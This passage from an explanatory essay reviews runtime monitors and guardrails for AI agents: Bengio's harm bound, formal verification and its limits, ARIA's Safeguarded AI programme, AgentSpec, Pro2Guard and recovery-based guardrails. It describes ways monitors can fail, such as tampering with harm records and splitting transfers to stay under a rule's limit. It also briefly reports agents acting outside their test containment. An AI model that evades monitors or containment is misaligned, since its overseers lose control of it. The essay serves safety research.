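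This approach changes the specification problem more than the others do. Instead of writing a safety rule, developers need a process that produces data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. Data can't distinguish two theories that predict the same observations and differ only in what they count as harm. For example, one might count harm when it happens and the other when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α both remain plausible. The monitor can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. But an eccentric theory that counts every email as harm would also survive if nothing in the data contradicted it, so whoever sets the priors has to deal with it.

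Bengio and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with random rewards. The average reward of each option depended on ten hidden binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards. A reward above a limit caused a simulated explosion and ended the run. They simulated 10,000 runs for each setting, with up to 25 choices per run.

When α was close to zero, the monitor rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. As α approached one, the monitor rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, the monitor did about as well as one that averaged over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. The experiment shows the trade-off between safety and reward but gives little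 reason to prefer the bound to an average. In this small problem, 95 percent confidence would require an α below about 0.00005, and at that level the monitor hardly lets the agent act.

The threshold also applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of an explosion, has a 93 percent chance of dying. If "harm" covers only the immediate result of an action, the monitor repeats the mistake of checking only whether the vehicle has already hit the wall. The theories also have to predict later harm, including whether a fallback could still prevent it. In the experiment, the run ended without penalty when the monitor had rejected every action, but a real agent may not be able to stop without consequences.

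### Proofs about models and events in the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to a symbolic model, and the physical world may not behave like that model. He argues that bodies, diseases and societies are so complicated that nobody will have the models or measurements to prove strong claims about the threats people most want to rule out.

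Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection, partly by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. To account for human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. But someone has to choose that set, and a set that covers everything people might do may leave no safe region, as with the car that could never enter traffic.

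They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to judge whatever plan the AI proposes. An AI could also cause a disaster through a plan whose effects it predicted badly. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically. So a model that is accurate for most plans could be wrong about the ones a powerful planner selects.

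Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets regulators and the public see and challenge them. Dickson's point that a proof cannot provide certainty about the world still stands, but proofs remain useful provided that nobody presents a system as safe when it has only been proved safe in the model.

Dickson's objection is weaker for software, where a model can match the real thing closely. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The match is still not perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers have broken into through physical properties of the hardware.

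### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

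ARIA has since changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that broadening the programme's general tools would now achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training such systems to the tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, because progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can also use the model without it.

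Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann judges an early international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and puts more weight on making society resilient. The plan still includes a main controller with a monitor and a backup as one possible design for later applications in fields such as energy and transport. A call for teams to build or attack verified security software closed on 1 July 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

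ARIA gave speed and politics as its reasons for the change, so the change is not evidence that the technical idea fails. But the most direct test of the idea, a demonstration of guaranteed AI control across several physical industries, will not take place as planned.

### Rules for language-model agents

Other researchers have built simpler monitors for agents already in use. *AgentSpec* (Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. For the online shop, a bank transfer could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount is over £500 and the recipient is new, and if so asks the owner. A rule can also stop the agent, make the language model reconsider, or carry out an action chosen in advance.

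In tests, the rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by agents that ran code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. They also made simulated cars obey every traffic law tested. Checking the rules took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model performed worse. Its household rules were right about 96 percent of the time when they flagged a danger, but they found only 71 percent of the dangers. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

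Zheng and colleagues would let language models draft specifications but not judge whether a draft is right. They want independent checks on each draft, including whether it is consistent, whether anything could satisfy it, and which requirement it serves. These checks would catch a rule that nothing could satisfy, but not a danger that both the model and the engineers had forgotten.

Rules of this kind describe a constraint set but don't ensure that the agent can keep obeying them. An agent that may not transfer more than £500 to a new recipient could send £400 five times. The owner can fix this by adding a running total to the state. The shop's £12,000 order is harder to handle, because a rule that acts when the account is about to be overdrawn is too late.

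*Pro2Guard* (2025), by the same three researchers and a colleague, anticipates unsafe states further in advance. It sorts an agent's situations into a finite list of states and estimates from recorded runs how often each state leads to each of the others. It uses these frequencies to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes when that probability passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it intervened early in up to 94 percent of unsafe household tasks.

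But the frequencies describe the agent that produced the recordings, so they may be wrong once its owners install a new language model. Wan and colleagues, whose analysis includes language-model planners, gave the same warning about error limits calibrated on one system's behaviour.

Every such monitor must also control all the agent's routes to the outside world. This is harder for an agent that writes and runs its own programs than for a robot with one set of motors. OpenAI reported in an August 2026 technical report that agents under test had acted outside the environment meant to contain them that July.

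### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models classify an output as harmful and block it. Blocking further purchases doesn't help the shop, because the £12,000 bill for earlier orders still arrives. If the supplier accepts cancellations until 14 days before payment is due on day 30, the agent has to cancel by day 16.

Pandya, Bajcsy and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build guardrails that can take this kind of action. They judge safety by where a sequence of actions leads, and represent the situation with the AI model's own latent state, much as the filter for the bag of sweets did. Through reinforcement learning, the guardrail learns to estimate whether disaster is still avoidable and to replace a risky action with one that leads back to safety. The same guardrail can work with different AI models. In simulations, it steered language-model agents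 away from car crashes and bankruptcy while they still did their tasks well.

This comes closest to the original Simplex idea, since it has a region based on recovery and an active fallback. But both were learned, so neither has the proof that made Simplex's fallback trustworthy. The simulations also had failures that designers could label with little disagreement, a collision or an empty account.

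| Method | State | What the monitor permits | Fallback | Who decides what is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The variables of the world model | Outputs that the verifier can show meet the specification | A separate, trusted backup | Ideally, the public through collective deliberation |
| Bengio and colleagues | All past observations | Actions with a bound on harm below the threshold | Ending the run, in the experiment | Whoever sets the priors and supplies data about harm |
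| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the facts a rule checks | Actions that break no rule | Stopping, asking a person, reconsidering or a preset action | Users, or a language model |
| *From Refusal to Recovery* | The AI model's latent state | Actions after which disaster still looks avoidable | A learned recovery policy | Designers who define failure in training |

The last column matters more for a general-purpose agent than for a warehouse robot, because the agent's actions affect people who have no say in its rules. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and her programme funds research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks. The shop's owner has a strong incentive to write a rule against bankruptcy, but customers might also want a rule against misleading descriptions, which would be harder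 to write and could reduce the owner's sales.
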